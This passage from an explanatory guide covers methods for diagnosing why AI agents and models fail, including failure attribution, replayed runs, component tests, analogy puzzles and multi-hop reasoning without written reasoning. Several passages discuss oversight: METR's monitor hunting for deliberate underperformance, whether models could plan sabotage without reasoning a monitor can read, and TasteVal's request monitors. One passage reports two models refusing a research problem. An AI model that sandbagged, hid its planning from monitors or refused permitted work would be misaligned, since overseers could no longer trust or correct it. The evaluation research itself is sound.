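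Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on the same dataset. The best scores for naming the step were 52% on the short logs (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 39% on the long ones (Claude Opus 4.8). All the scores on the long logs are multiples of 1/28, which suggests they come from only 28 logs, so small differences between models mean little.

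A judge model can itself score poorly for several reasons. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of seven small models, and these usually picked out the failing step more often than the models did when asked. The models' activations may therefore contain information about the error that is missing from their answers, although the classifiers had the advantage of training on labelled examples.

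Rahman and colleagues gave judges a harder test, using realistic runs of up to 200 steps. The best of six models found the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software-engineering runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. Counting answers within three steps of the mistake, which is often close enough to show a person where to start reading, raised the best scores to 49% and 54%.

High scores on such tests can also be misleading. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing test suites. On the failures whose decisive step could be confirmed by experiment, this strategy did little better than chance.

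All these scores treat human labels as the truth, but experts don't always agree. Rahman and colleagues' annotators agreed well on where the first mistake was, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement when three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to a failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one marked 56.1%. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might see nothing wrong with starting by writing code. Much of the difference probably comes from the instructions. Rahman and colleagues gave their annotators a strict definition of an error, while In and colleagues deliberately gave theirs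 no guidance on what to look for.

In and colleagues conclude that models score low more because the task demands a single right answer than because they lack ability. When they compared each model's ranking of suspect steps with the experts' combined ranking, five of the six models beat chance on every measure, and the sixth, o3-mini, fell slightly below chance on some. This supports part of their conclusion, but it shows only that models and experts suspect similar steps, and both could be wrong in the same way about what caused the failure.

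An evaluator deciding what to repair may not need every label to be right. On the long Who&When logs, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, despite their poor accuracy on individual runs. This works only if the judge's mistakes aren't consistently biased for or against one agent or component.

### Whether written reasoning shows the cause

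Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning sometimes shows that the model misread a number or chose an unworkable plan. If the wrong number then appears in the answer, that is fairly strong evidence that the misreading caused the failure.

The reasoning often gives no such clue. Rahman and colleagues found that agents never acknowledged their first mistake in 38.5% of the runs that contained one. When nothing was visibly broken, the agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. The step where damage appears can also be misleading. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that the step that carries out a harmful action, such as an improper refund, is usually not the step that decided on it.

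A model's reasoning is even weaker evidence of whether it failed on purpose. METR looked for signs of deliberate failure in 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found none. But its automatic monitor had caught only 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, and some of the reasoning was in odd, non-standard language. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide such reasoning.

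*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) raises a more general objection, which applies to every label based on reading alone. It argues that a finished transcript doesn't show whether a problem caused the failure or merely accompanied it. If an agent makes a muddled plan in the same runs in which it misreads a file, a reader cannot tell which problem made the runs fail. Comparing failed runs with successful ones helps, because an error that is equally common in both is a poor explanation. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes a tool, FAMAS, that ranks agents this way. The comparison still shows only a correlation, so to establish the cause, the evaluator has to change something and run the agent again.

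### Replaying a run with one step corrected

An evaluator can test whether a suspected error caused the failure by restoring the situation just before it, replacing that one action with a better one and letting the same agent continue. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for a step and counts the step as a cause if at least one of them leads to success. This rule counts too many steps as causes when the agent behaves differently each time. If each retry has a 10% chance of succeeding whatever the replacement, five retries will produce at least one success 41% of the time.

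Canale and Soulis deal with this problem by adding a placebo. They also replay the agent's original action from the same point, and subtract that success rate from the one after the correction:

causal repair = success rate after the corrected action − success rate after the original action

Each version is run five times. If the agent succeeded four times after the correction and once after the placebo, the causal repair would be 60 percentage points.

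Their 62 failed runs came from a simulated online retailer where agents handled late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. They chose failures that the agents repeated on fresh attempts, and left out runs that had simply run out of steps. Replaying the original action succeeded only 3.5% of the time on average. They then asked 13 models to read each transcript and propose one replacement action. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points, but no model was reliably better than any other, and there were 5 runs that none of them could repair. Requiring a strong model to act at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so the trick that works on labelled datasets does not work here.

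A successful repair shows that the run could still be saved at that step, but the run may have first gone wrong at a different one. The suspected step may still be at fault if the repair fails, because the agent may make another mistake later. In the two-step example, a perfect correction of step one would save only about a quarter of the runs that failed there. When steps interact like this, Shah re-runs the agent with different combinations of steps changed and uses Shapley values to divide the credit among them. In an artificial test with two interacting steps and one irrelevant step, the method gave the interacting steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the irrelevant step almost nothing, which matches how the test was built.

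The correction may also supply more than one component. Telling an agent to open a particular policy document tells it both to consult the policy and where to find it. Canale and Soulis removed free text from the replacement actions so that the model proposing them could not pass the agent a plan, but even an action without text can supply some of the reasoning the agent would otherwise have to do. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses a narrower test, which keeps the agent at one decision point and edits only the information it sees. If the agent decides correctly once a lost detail is restored, the problem is more likely to be how the system keeps track of information than how the agent reasons.

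All these tests depend on restoring the earlier situation accurately. Canale and Soulis could re-run every recorded action and check that each result matched exactly, because their simulated company always responds the same way. A live website may have changed since the original run, and *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats randomness and hidden state as reasons to check a reconstructed run before using it for such experiments. To build Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, researchers replayed successful runs up to a chosen step and inserted one error there, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known origin. A judge can be tested against these without dispute over the labels, although inserted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make themselves.

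## Testing each component on its own

Writing a separate test for each component and comparing the results with the composite score is more direct than replaying a run. A replay can show where the run went wrong, but the correction made in it may supply more than one component. If the model does far worse on one component than on the others, that component is the likely bottleneck. If it scores well on every component but still fails the composite, either it has trouble combining them or the separate tests were too easy.

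Suppose a task has two parts and a model succeeds at each 90% of the time. Under the product model, it should complete 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the tasks. If it completes only 40%, then it successfully combines the parts in 0.40/0.81, or about 49%, of the tasks where both parts work. This estimate doesn't depend much on the assumption that the two parts fail independently. Both parts will work on 80% of the tasks if their failures never coincide and on 90% if they always do, so the success rate for combining them must be between 44% and 50%.

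Combining covers everything the task requires beyond the parts the evaluator tested, such as noticing that the task needs both parts, doing them in the right order and using the result of one in the other. If the claim is that the model can reason in several steps, combining is part of the target capability, so high scores on the separate steps are not enough to support the claim. Combining is incidental to a claim that the model knows certain facts.

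### Making the tests comparable

The calculation assumes that each part is as hard in its own test as it is in the composite. If the composite involves four-digit sums and the separate test uses two-digit ones, a weakness at addition will look like trouble combining the parts. One way to compare difficulty is by how long people take. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates these times for 43 benchmarks, using existing records for some, small trials with people for others and estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. Human time is an imperfect guide, though, because a step that people find quick may be hard for a model. For example, o3 often misread the coloured grids in ConceptARC, which people read at a glance.

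Component tests match the composite test more closely when their questions are taken from the composite questions. An evaluator who asks for the capital of Hamlet's country can also ask which country Hamlet comes from and what the capital of Denmark is. The evaluator can then look only at the composite questions whose parts the model answered correctly, without assuming that success on one part is independent of success on another. Both tests should also use the same answer format and tools, and give the model the same freedom to reason in writing.

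The evaluator also has to decide what input each component receives. *Omanic* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step questions, compares two procedures. The first isolates the current step by giving the model the correct answers to the earlier steps. The second has the model work from its own earlier answers, so earlier mistakes can also lower the score. Even with correct inputs, a short test can overstate how well a component works late in a long task, as the running totals in Sinha and colleagues' experiment showed.

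### Comprehension checks

Almost every test requires the model to understand the task's conditions, and evaluators can check this component separately. Wu, Qiu and colleagues did so in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), while investigating whether language models had learned general methods or only memorised familiar cases. They changed the usual conditions of 11 tasks without changing the reasoning required. In one task, the models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where there is no digit 9 and 10 comes straight after 8. A model that gets such a sum wrong may be bad at adding in an unfamiliar base, or it may have ignored the instruction and added in base 10.

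To separate these explanations, Wu and colleagues used a *counterfactual comprehension check*, a much simpler question whose answer depends on the changed condition. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 18 is a good check because it is 20 in base 9 and 19 in base 10, while the number after 17 is 18 in both bases and can't distinguish them. Another task was to judge whether a four-move chess opening was legal with the knights and bishops swapped. For that check, they asked where those pieces started.

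If a model passes a check that it understands the changed conditions but still does much worse under them, it probably didn't misunderstand them. If it fails the check, the drop in its score is ambiguous. GPT-4 usually passed, but its scores still fell. When it had to draw objects upside down or on their side, the check was to also draw a line at the top of the picture. In some cases it turned the line correctly but not the object.

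Passing the check does not show that the changed task is otherwise as easy as the original, and Wu and colleagues doubt that an objective measure of difficulty exists. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average than in base 10, and base 11 has an extra digit to learn. Another task was to name a note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. Musicians often do this by recalling the note in the usual key and then transposing it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues answer that relying on this extra step may itself be a sign that a model has learned the melody too narrowly. That is a reasonable reply if the claim is about flexible knowledge of melodies, but it doesn't show whether the model failed to recall the note or to transpose it.

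### Letter-string analogies in shuffled alphabets

The dispute over letter-string analogies is largely about how much such checks can show. It began with puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. If a b c d becomes a b c e, for example, most people would turn i j k l into i j k m. The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of these puzzles. Sceptics suspected that the model had seen many similar puzzles in its training data.

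Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, tested this by shuffling the alphabet, so that it began x y l k w b f, and by using steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of puzzle, while 121 students did about as well as on the originals. GPT-3 could still remove a repeated letter and sort, neither of which requires finding a new letter in the alphabet. Their comprehension checks were puzzles with only one unfamiliar feature, such as a shuffled alphabet with steps of one. GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on all but one type. That is a low bar, and the checks could not isolate a component because they were complete analogy puzzles.

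Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a wider range of alphabets, with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved or with symbols in place of letters. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People's accuracy stayed roughly constant as the alphabet changed, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. The contrast was weaker on harder puzzles because people did badly too, getting 36% right when the puzzle had one added complication, such as a longer string.

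#### The counting explanation

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They attributed the models' errors on shuffled-alphabet problems to the counting needed to find each letter's position. To test this, they gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It typically used the code to look up the letters' positions, and its accuracy was not significantly different from that of about 200 human participants. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse than the participants.

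But GPT-4 was also free to reason in writing when it had code, and usually did so at length, whereas the prompt without code told it to give only the answer. Written reasoning alone might have let it work through the alphabet a few letters at a time. Webb and colleagues did not test GPT-4 with written reasoning and no code, so their result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from being able to count. They got similar results with a new alphabet, which makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation but doesn't separate the effect of counting from that of written reasoning.

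The sample was also small. GPT-4's written answers varied so much in form that Webb and colleagues scored them by hand, and they used only 120 puzzles with code, compared with 600 without. GPT-4 made 50 errors, for an accuracy of 58% (95% confidence interval about 49% to 67%). A sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference between GPT-4 and people. The errors were also concentrated in a few types of puzzle.

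| Type of puzzle | Correct with steps of one (out of 10) | Correct with steps of two (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Replace the last letter with a later one | 10 | 9 |
| Replace the first letter with an earlier one | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Fix a letter that is out of sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Sort the letters | 3 | 3 |

GPT-4 probably did poorly on sorting because it chose the wrong rule, not because it counted badly. Once a program has the letters' positions, it can sort them in one line. In one sorting puzzle, swapping the second and fourth letters fits the example as well as sorting does, but gives a different answer. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of the 50 errors followed a valid alternative rule like this, nearly all of them in the fixing and sorting puzzles. They note that people make such errors at a similar rate. GPT-4's mistakes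 therefore look more human, but the score also partly measures agreement with the puzzle designers' preferred rule.

The sequences with steps of two support the counting explanation better. In the nine that GPT-4 got wrong, it treated the gap between letters as one instead of measuring it with code. It did use code to measure the gap in the one it got right. The errors could also be a failure to infer the rule, if GPT-4 did not detect that the size of the gap mattered.

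#### What the successor checks show

Lewis and Mitchell reject the idea that the puzzles require counting. In Hodel and West's alphabet, b f z t becomes b f z n because n comes right after t. A solver has to see this but doesn't need to know that t is the ninth letter. Lewis and Mitchell tested this step by giving the models an alphabet and asking which letter comes after or before a given one. For letters that had moved, or whose neighbour had moved, GPT-4 was right 100% of the time about the next letter and 97% of the time about the previous one. GPT-3.5 scored 95% and 75%. GPT-3, which they could test only on the next letter, scored 82%.

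The checks are good evidence that GPT-4 could find neighbouring letters when asked. But in a puzzle, it has to notice unprompted that one letter follows another. To fix or sort a string, it also has to work out the order of five letters at once. A model could pass every check and still lose track of positions in those puzzles.

Difficulty with counting is not a convincing explanation for the models' failures on puzzles with symbol alphabets. The simplest of these puzzles used alphabets of only ten symbols and required only replacing a symbol with the next or previous one. GPT-4 had answered every check on those two steps correctly, yet the models' accuracy on the simplest puzzles fell most with the symbol alphabets. However, there were only 40 of these simplest symbol puzzles, and Webb and colleagues did not try their version with code on symbols.

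Counting therefore probably explains some of GPT-4's failures, especially with steps of two, but not all of them. The rest could come from weak analogical reasoning or from having to answer at once, since Lewis and Mitchell did not allow written reasoning either. They deliberately used simple prompts, which they and Webb and colleagues consider the most appropriate way to test analogical reasoning in these models. This limits the claim to analogies that a model can solve without writing anything down. To find the cause of the remaining failures, an evaluator could separately test whether the model can describe the change in the example and whether it can apply a stated rule to a new string.

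These experiments all used models released by early 2024. A 2026 review, *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy and Metaphors with the Minimal Cognitive Grid*, still cites Lewis and Mitchell's results for shuffled alphabets, and there appear to be no published results for newer models on the same puzzles. The dispute is therefore weak evidence about current models, which often reason in writing and run code.

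*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests newer small models, but with the ordinary alphabet. With two worked examples in the prompt, they mostly solved puzzles in which the last of three letters moves forward by one. They did worse when the first letter moved back by one. Scoring each letter of the answer separately narrows down the problem. On the backward puzzles, Google's Gemma got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time, but always got the unchanged last letter right. So it could copy letters, and its weakness was either in working out the change or in stepping backwards through the alphabet.

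### Knowing two facts without connecting them

Factual questions allow a cleaner comparison than analogies because an evaluator can test each component with one short question. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), Press and colleagues introduced the term *compositionality gap* in 2023 for cases in which a model answers two questions correctly but fails a third that combines them. Researchers call each of the combined facts a *hop*. Later studies found that these failures vary a good deal by subject and setting.

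*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a small test of three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. Each model answered 20 questions that asked only for a first fact, 20 that asked only for a second, and 20 that combined the two. The models got 19 or 20 right on the first fact and all 20 right on the second, but only 11 or 12 right on the combined questions. With only 20 questions, a score of 12 has a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. When the models got a combined question wrong, they usually gave the first fact as the answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. A model that does this has found the first fact, so it has either misread what the question asks for or failed to go on to the second.

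The gap also appears in a larger test, *Omanic*. When models answered all the single-step questions correctly, they answered the full question correctly only about 60% of the time without written reasoning.

Success on a combined question can mislead too, because a model may reach the answer without using both facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer correctly just because it has learned to associate Johansson with the United States. The researchers therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data. A single score for chaining facts would hide a large difference among the remaining questions. The best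 models connected facts they knew 80% of the time when the middle answer was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year, as in the Johansson question.

Invented facts rule out such shortcuts more reliably. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes an experiment that trained Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on facts that the researchers had made up. The models could not connect two invented facts without written reasoning, but they could sometimes connect an invented fact with a real one. This suggests that they had some ability to chain facts, and that whether they could use it depended partly on how they had learned the facts. A model can therefore pass a separate test of each fact and still not know them in a way that lets it combine them. (Internal evidence can help to explain why.)

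### Longer chains and newer models

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026), Greenblatt tested newer models on questions that chain together real facts chosen to be unrelated. A typical question asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Greenblatt chose the questions so that always guessing the most likely answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

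GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step ones, so it did no better than guessing on the three-step questions. Newer models did much better, especially when the prompt included *filler*, which is text that is irrelevant to the question but gives the model more computation before it has to answer. The filler here was the numbers from 1 to 300.

| Model | Two steps | Two-step score squared | Three steps |
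|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 36% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without filler | 46% | 21% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 10% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4, without filler | 17% | 3% | 5% |

A two-step question requires the model to connect facts once, and a three-step question requires it to do so twice. If the model nearly always knows the single facts and each connection has the same independent chance of success, its three-step score should be the square of its two-step score. The measured scores roughly fit this, although the questions differ in more than length. By the same reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro should answer about 22% of four-step questions correctly, but every model in the study was at or near chance on those. This suggests that the models could connect only a limited number of facts before answering, rather than having the same chance of failure at every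 connection.

Claude Opus 4.5 probably knew the facts. It answered 99.7% of the single-step questions correctly, and 96.8% of the chains when it could reason in writing. Greenblatt does not say whether it could also reason in writing on the single-step questions, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. In another test, the prompt included tables with all the relevant facts. With the tables and the question repeated, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question and more than 75% of the four-step ones. So it could follow a chain when it only had to match text in the prompt, and its difficulty was in recalling one fact from memory and using it to recall another.

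A comparison between two kinds of sum supports the same conclusion. Opus 4.5 added two remembered numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, with 85.7% accuracy. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. Naming an element from its atomic number is easy on its own, so the product model would predict only a small drop. The sums in the harder questions included no atomic numbers, but this probably matters little, since each model did about equally well on the different kinds of simple sum.

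The results for Gemini call for some caution because its reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt started Gemini's answer for it and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. The scores also depend on which facts the questions use. With better-known facts, Opus 4's score on two-step questions rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

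This weakness hardly matters when the model can reason in writing, but it matters a great deal to the argument that a model could not plan anything complicated without leaving written reasoning for a monitor to read. However, Greenblatt expects the facts a model would need for sabotage to be more closely associated than the ones in these questions, so low scores here may understate what it could do without writing anything down.

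The limit has also risen since Greenblatt's study. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at roughly four to five steps without visible reasoning, even when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two to three for GPT-5.6 Sol. One hypothesis in the post is that "looping", which passes information through a model's layers more than once, gives the model several chances to retrieve a fact. Four-step questions, which every model in Greenblatt's study failed, may now be too short to find the limit of the best models.

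## Supplying a component and measuring the gain

A model that passes every component test may still fail when it has to use the same skills in the full task. An evaluator can instead give the model the full task with one part already done, called a *supplied component*. The rise in the score shows how much the model lost by doing that part itself. For example, if a model can solve a puzzle only after someone has described the pictures correctly, it probably failed before because it misread them.

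### Forms of help

One way to help a model is to put correct intermediate results in the prompt. *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (2026) does this for technical questions about Hitachi software, which require a model to recall facts, reason to a conclusion and compose a full answer. One prompt adds the relevant facts, and another adds the correct conclusion. A higher score with the facts shows that recall was weak, and a further gain with the conclusion shows that reasoning was weak too. Any errors that remain once the conclusion is supplied come from composing the answer.

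In a long task, the evaluator may have to update the help at every step. In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) built simple games in which a program tracks the true state. In one game, the model deletes items from a list by position, and each deletion shifts the positions of the items after it. The program can show the model the current list, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct it from its earlier moves.

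Help can also come from a person who gives a hint, a stronger model that takes over one stage of the task, or a tool, such as the Python interpreter that Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 in the dispute over analogies. Alternatively, the evaluator can give every candidate the same partner, so that differences between candidates in the skill the partner supplies no longer affect the comparison.

A small gain from supplying a component doesn't prove that the model was already good at it, because help sometimes interferes with the model's work. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) considers an ideal critic that interrupts an agent only on runs that would otherwise fail. This critic would raise success by only 3 to 8 percentage points, whereas running the task twice and keeping the better result would add 11 to 17, probably because interrupting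 the agent disrupts it. In the games that Rakhsha and colleagues built, replacing the record of earlier moves with a summary helped models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but hurt those with 14 and 32 billion. The models also did worse if the worked examples in the prompt did not show the help in the format they would later receive.

### Four conditions

A full experiment compares the baseline with three conditions that give the model the suspected part, the target part, or irrelevant material of the same length. The table applies the product model, with hypothetical probabilities, to a puzzle that requires reading pictures and inferring a rule.

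| Condition | Reading weak (30%), inference good (80%) | Reading good (80%), inference weak (30%) | Both mediocre (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Correct description of the pictures | 80% | 30% | 49% |
| Correct rule | 30% | 80% | 49% |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | 24% | 24% | 24% |

The baseline is the same in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them. Describing the pictures raises the score in every case, because the model never reads them perfectly. An evaluator who tried only that would find some evidence that perception was to blame, even when inference was the bottleneck. Supplying the rule as well shows which part matters more.

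A fifth condition, with both parts supplied, can reveal a third weakness, such as drawing the finished grid badly. But giving a model every kind of help does not necessarily produce its best score. On school mathematics problems, Liu found that a small model scored 43% with tools, structured reasoning and reflection, but 24% when it also received memory and planning instructions.

Testing two kinds of help separately and together also shows whether the effect of one depends on the other. *CausGround* (2026) gave agents that plan physical tasks a structured description of their situation, information about what each action requires and changes, or both. For Qwen3.5-27B, the description alone raised success by 2.7 points, from 33.3% to 36.0%, but it added 9.4 points when the model also had the information about actions. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the description added 9.3 points alone and 2.6 points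 when combined with that information.

The condition with irrelevant help can overturn a result. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes giving English tests to a small model trained only on French. Adding a short French–English vocabulary to each question seemed to raise scores by 5 to 9 points on three tests, but part of this gain came from a change in the answer format made at the same time. With the format held constant, the relevant vocabulary added 2.3 points and random entries added 2.6, so the model was evidently not using the translations.

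Length can also reduce the gain from the help. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that when small models wrote hints for themselves, longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and that the long ones were often repetitive or off topic. So if the irrelevant text is much shorter than the real help, the comparison may understate what the help contributed.

### Describing the pictures in abstract puzzles

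In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this method to investigate why models that can process images do badly on puzzles like those in ARC, the collection that inspired ConceptARC. They suspected that the models misread the pictures. They first had a model describe each picture in words, then gave a model both the descriptions and the original pictures to solve the puzzle.

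The model in the first stage receives only one picture at a time. If it received the before and after pictures together, it might write that the green block had rotated, which would reveal the rule. It is also prompted to describe the same general features, such as objects, colours and shapes, for every puzzle in a collection.

When GPT-4o did both stages, its score on Mini-ARC, a set of small grid puzzles, rose from 8% to 20%. Its score on Bongard-LOGO, where the task is to decide whether a new drawing fits a concept shown in other drawings, rose from 62% to 73%. In ACRE, the model sees which objects make a board light up and has to predict what new combinations will do. The researchers compared four set-ups on ACRE, using GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model.

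| Who describes the pictures | Who solves the puzzle | ACRE score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5 | 82.5% |
| Nobody | GPT-4o | 93% |

GPT-4o's descriptions closed about 60 points of the 71-point gap between the two models. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently work out most of the answers once it had good descriptions of the pictures.

The researchers also read the models' reasoning on samples of puzzles and attributed each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. In the table, perception errors include misreading the examples or the test picture, and reasoning errors include inferring the wrong rule or misapplying the right one.

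| Change | Puzzles sampled | Perception errors | Reasoning errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC: GPT-4o adds its own descriptions | 50 | 39 → 24 | 5 → 13 | 6 → 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO: GPT-4o adds its own descriptions | 100 | 32 → 13 | 6 → 14 | 62 → 73 |
| ACRE: LLaVA-1.5 adds its own descriptions | 50 | 32 → 25 | 6 → 7 | 12 → 18 |
| ACRE: GPT-4o's descriptions replace LLaVA-1.5's | 50 | 25 → 0 | 7 → 9 | 18 → 41 |

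Reasoning errors became more common, probably because more puzzles reached the reasoning stage. On Mini-ARC, GPT-4o read the examples correctly in 12 puzzles before the change and inferred the wrong rule in 4 of them. After the change, it read them correctly in 28 puzzles and inferred the wrong rule in 9, so the failure rate stayed at about a third.

#### How much the puzzles depend on perception

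Wang and colleagues conclude that perception is the main bottleneck. Their evidence supports this for the models they tested, but it doesn't show that the models reason well. GPT-4o still failed four fifths of the Mini-ARC puzzles. Some of those failures were misreadings that the descriptions did not fix, but others were reasoning errors. GPT-4o read the examples correctly in 28 puzzles and inferred the right rule in only 19 of them. It then read the test picture correctly in 17 of those 19, and applied the rule correctly in 13 of those 17. If it read every picture perfectly and its reasoning stayed as reliable, it would solve about 19/28 × 13/17, or 52%, of the puzzles. The figure could be lower if the puzzles with easy pictures also have easy rules.

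The extra stage also gives the model more computation. A puzzle with three example pairs and one test picture requires seven descriptions, all written before the model tries to find the rule. The researchers attribute the whole gain to better perception, but they did not include a condition in which the model wrote an equal amount about something else. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) controls for computation by comparing planning methods with an ordinary agent given the same amount.

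The error counts are partial evidence against this objection. If extra computation had helped in general, GPT-4o should also have become better at inferring rules from examples it had read correctly, and it did not. But the "before" rate comes from only 12 puzzles, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed.

The researchers also did not test the model with the target part supplied. They could have stated the correct rule and left the model to read the pictures, or given LLaVA-1.5's descriptions to GPT-4o without the pictures. Either would have shown how much a model that still reads pictures badly gains from better reasoning.

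LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, so the sizes of the gains are weak evidence about current systems. But o3's trouble with images on ConceptARC suggests that the problem lasted at least into 2025.

### Giving every candidate the same partner

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well 20 models and 24 human experts could design experiments in AI research and learn from the results. In an ordinary test of research, a candidate with good ideas may fail because it writes faulty code. TasteVal supplies every candidate with the same coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The candidate only describes experiments, and the agent carries them out.

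Each candidate tries to get the best score it can on eight research problems, such as choosing text for training a small language model. It can use one processor for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn measure skill by how quickly a candidate uses that time to reach a given score:

compute multiplier = processor hours the best human expert needed / processor hours the model needed

The multiplier compares how long each run took to reach the final score of the worse run, since both runs reached that score. If an expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. The researchers first compare models far above or below human level with another model, then convert the result.

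Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results differ greatly among the eight problems. The multiplier measures speed, not final quality. By the end of the 40 hours, Opus 5.5's improvement over a simple starting solution was only 1.14 times the best expert's.

Differences in coding skill no longer explain much of the gap between candidates, so other weaknesses are easier to see. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In a conventional test, programming errors could have hidden this weakness.

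#### Keeping the partner's ideas out

If the candidate asked vaguely for a better model, a strong coding agent might choose a good experiment by itself, doing some of the candidate's reasoning. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore told the agent to reject incomplete requests and to report results without interpreting them or suggesting what to try next. One automatic monitor checks each request before the agent sees it, and another checks each report for advice and for scores on the hidden test data. On 30 requests from early runs, the first monitor's decisions all matched the researchers'. The coding agent isn't told whether a person or a model is giving the instructions.

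Writing a complete specification, as these rules require, is itself an auxiliary demand. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 requests per run in the best human runs and 0.5 per run in those by Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the rejections of human requests were for leaving out necessary details. Rejected requests used no processor time, and people had far fewer of them by the end, so the effect on the multiplier is probably modest.

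#### Whether the split lowered the scores

Separating the roles could also make a good researcher look worse, because the researcher never sees the code. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone. Its multiplier was 0.84 when it directed a second copy of itself and 0.80 when it worked alone, a ratio of 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.67). They found no sign that the split lowered scores, but the confidence interval includes a loss of about 30%.

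The check covers only one model, which was already as good at coding as its partner. It therefore measures how much performance drops when the work is divided. Running an older model such as GPT-4 both alone and with the partner would have measured the benefit of receiving a better coder. TasteVal can rank candidates without this information, but it can't measure how much of a weak model's failure on ordinary research tasks comes from poor coding.

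#### Refusals

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to work on one of the eight problems. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data, since a refusal doesn't show how well a model would have designed the experiments. They then compared every candidate on the seven remaining problems, in case the missing one was unusually hard or easy. Opus 5.5's multiplier fell only from 2.30 to 2.25. Counting the refusals as failures would make sense for measuring something else, such as how much research a company could do with the model as released.

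### When the supplied part belongs to the target

A large gain from supplying a component does not always show that the model has the capability being tested. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studies questions about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, it divides this reasoning into three steps: inferring the unknown facts from what actually happened (*abduction*), changing one condition, and predicting the result.

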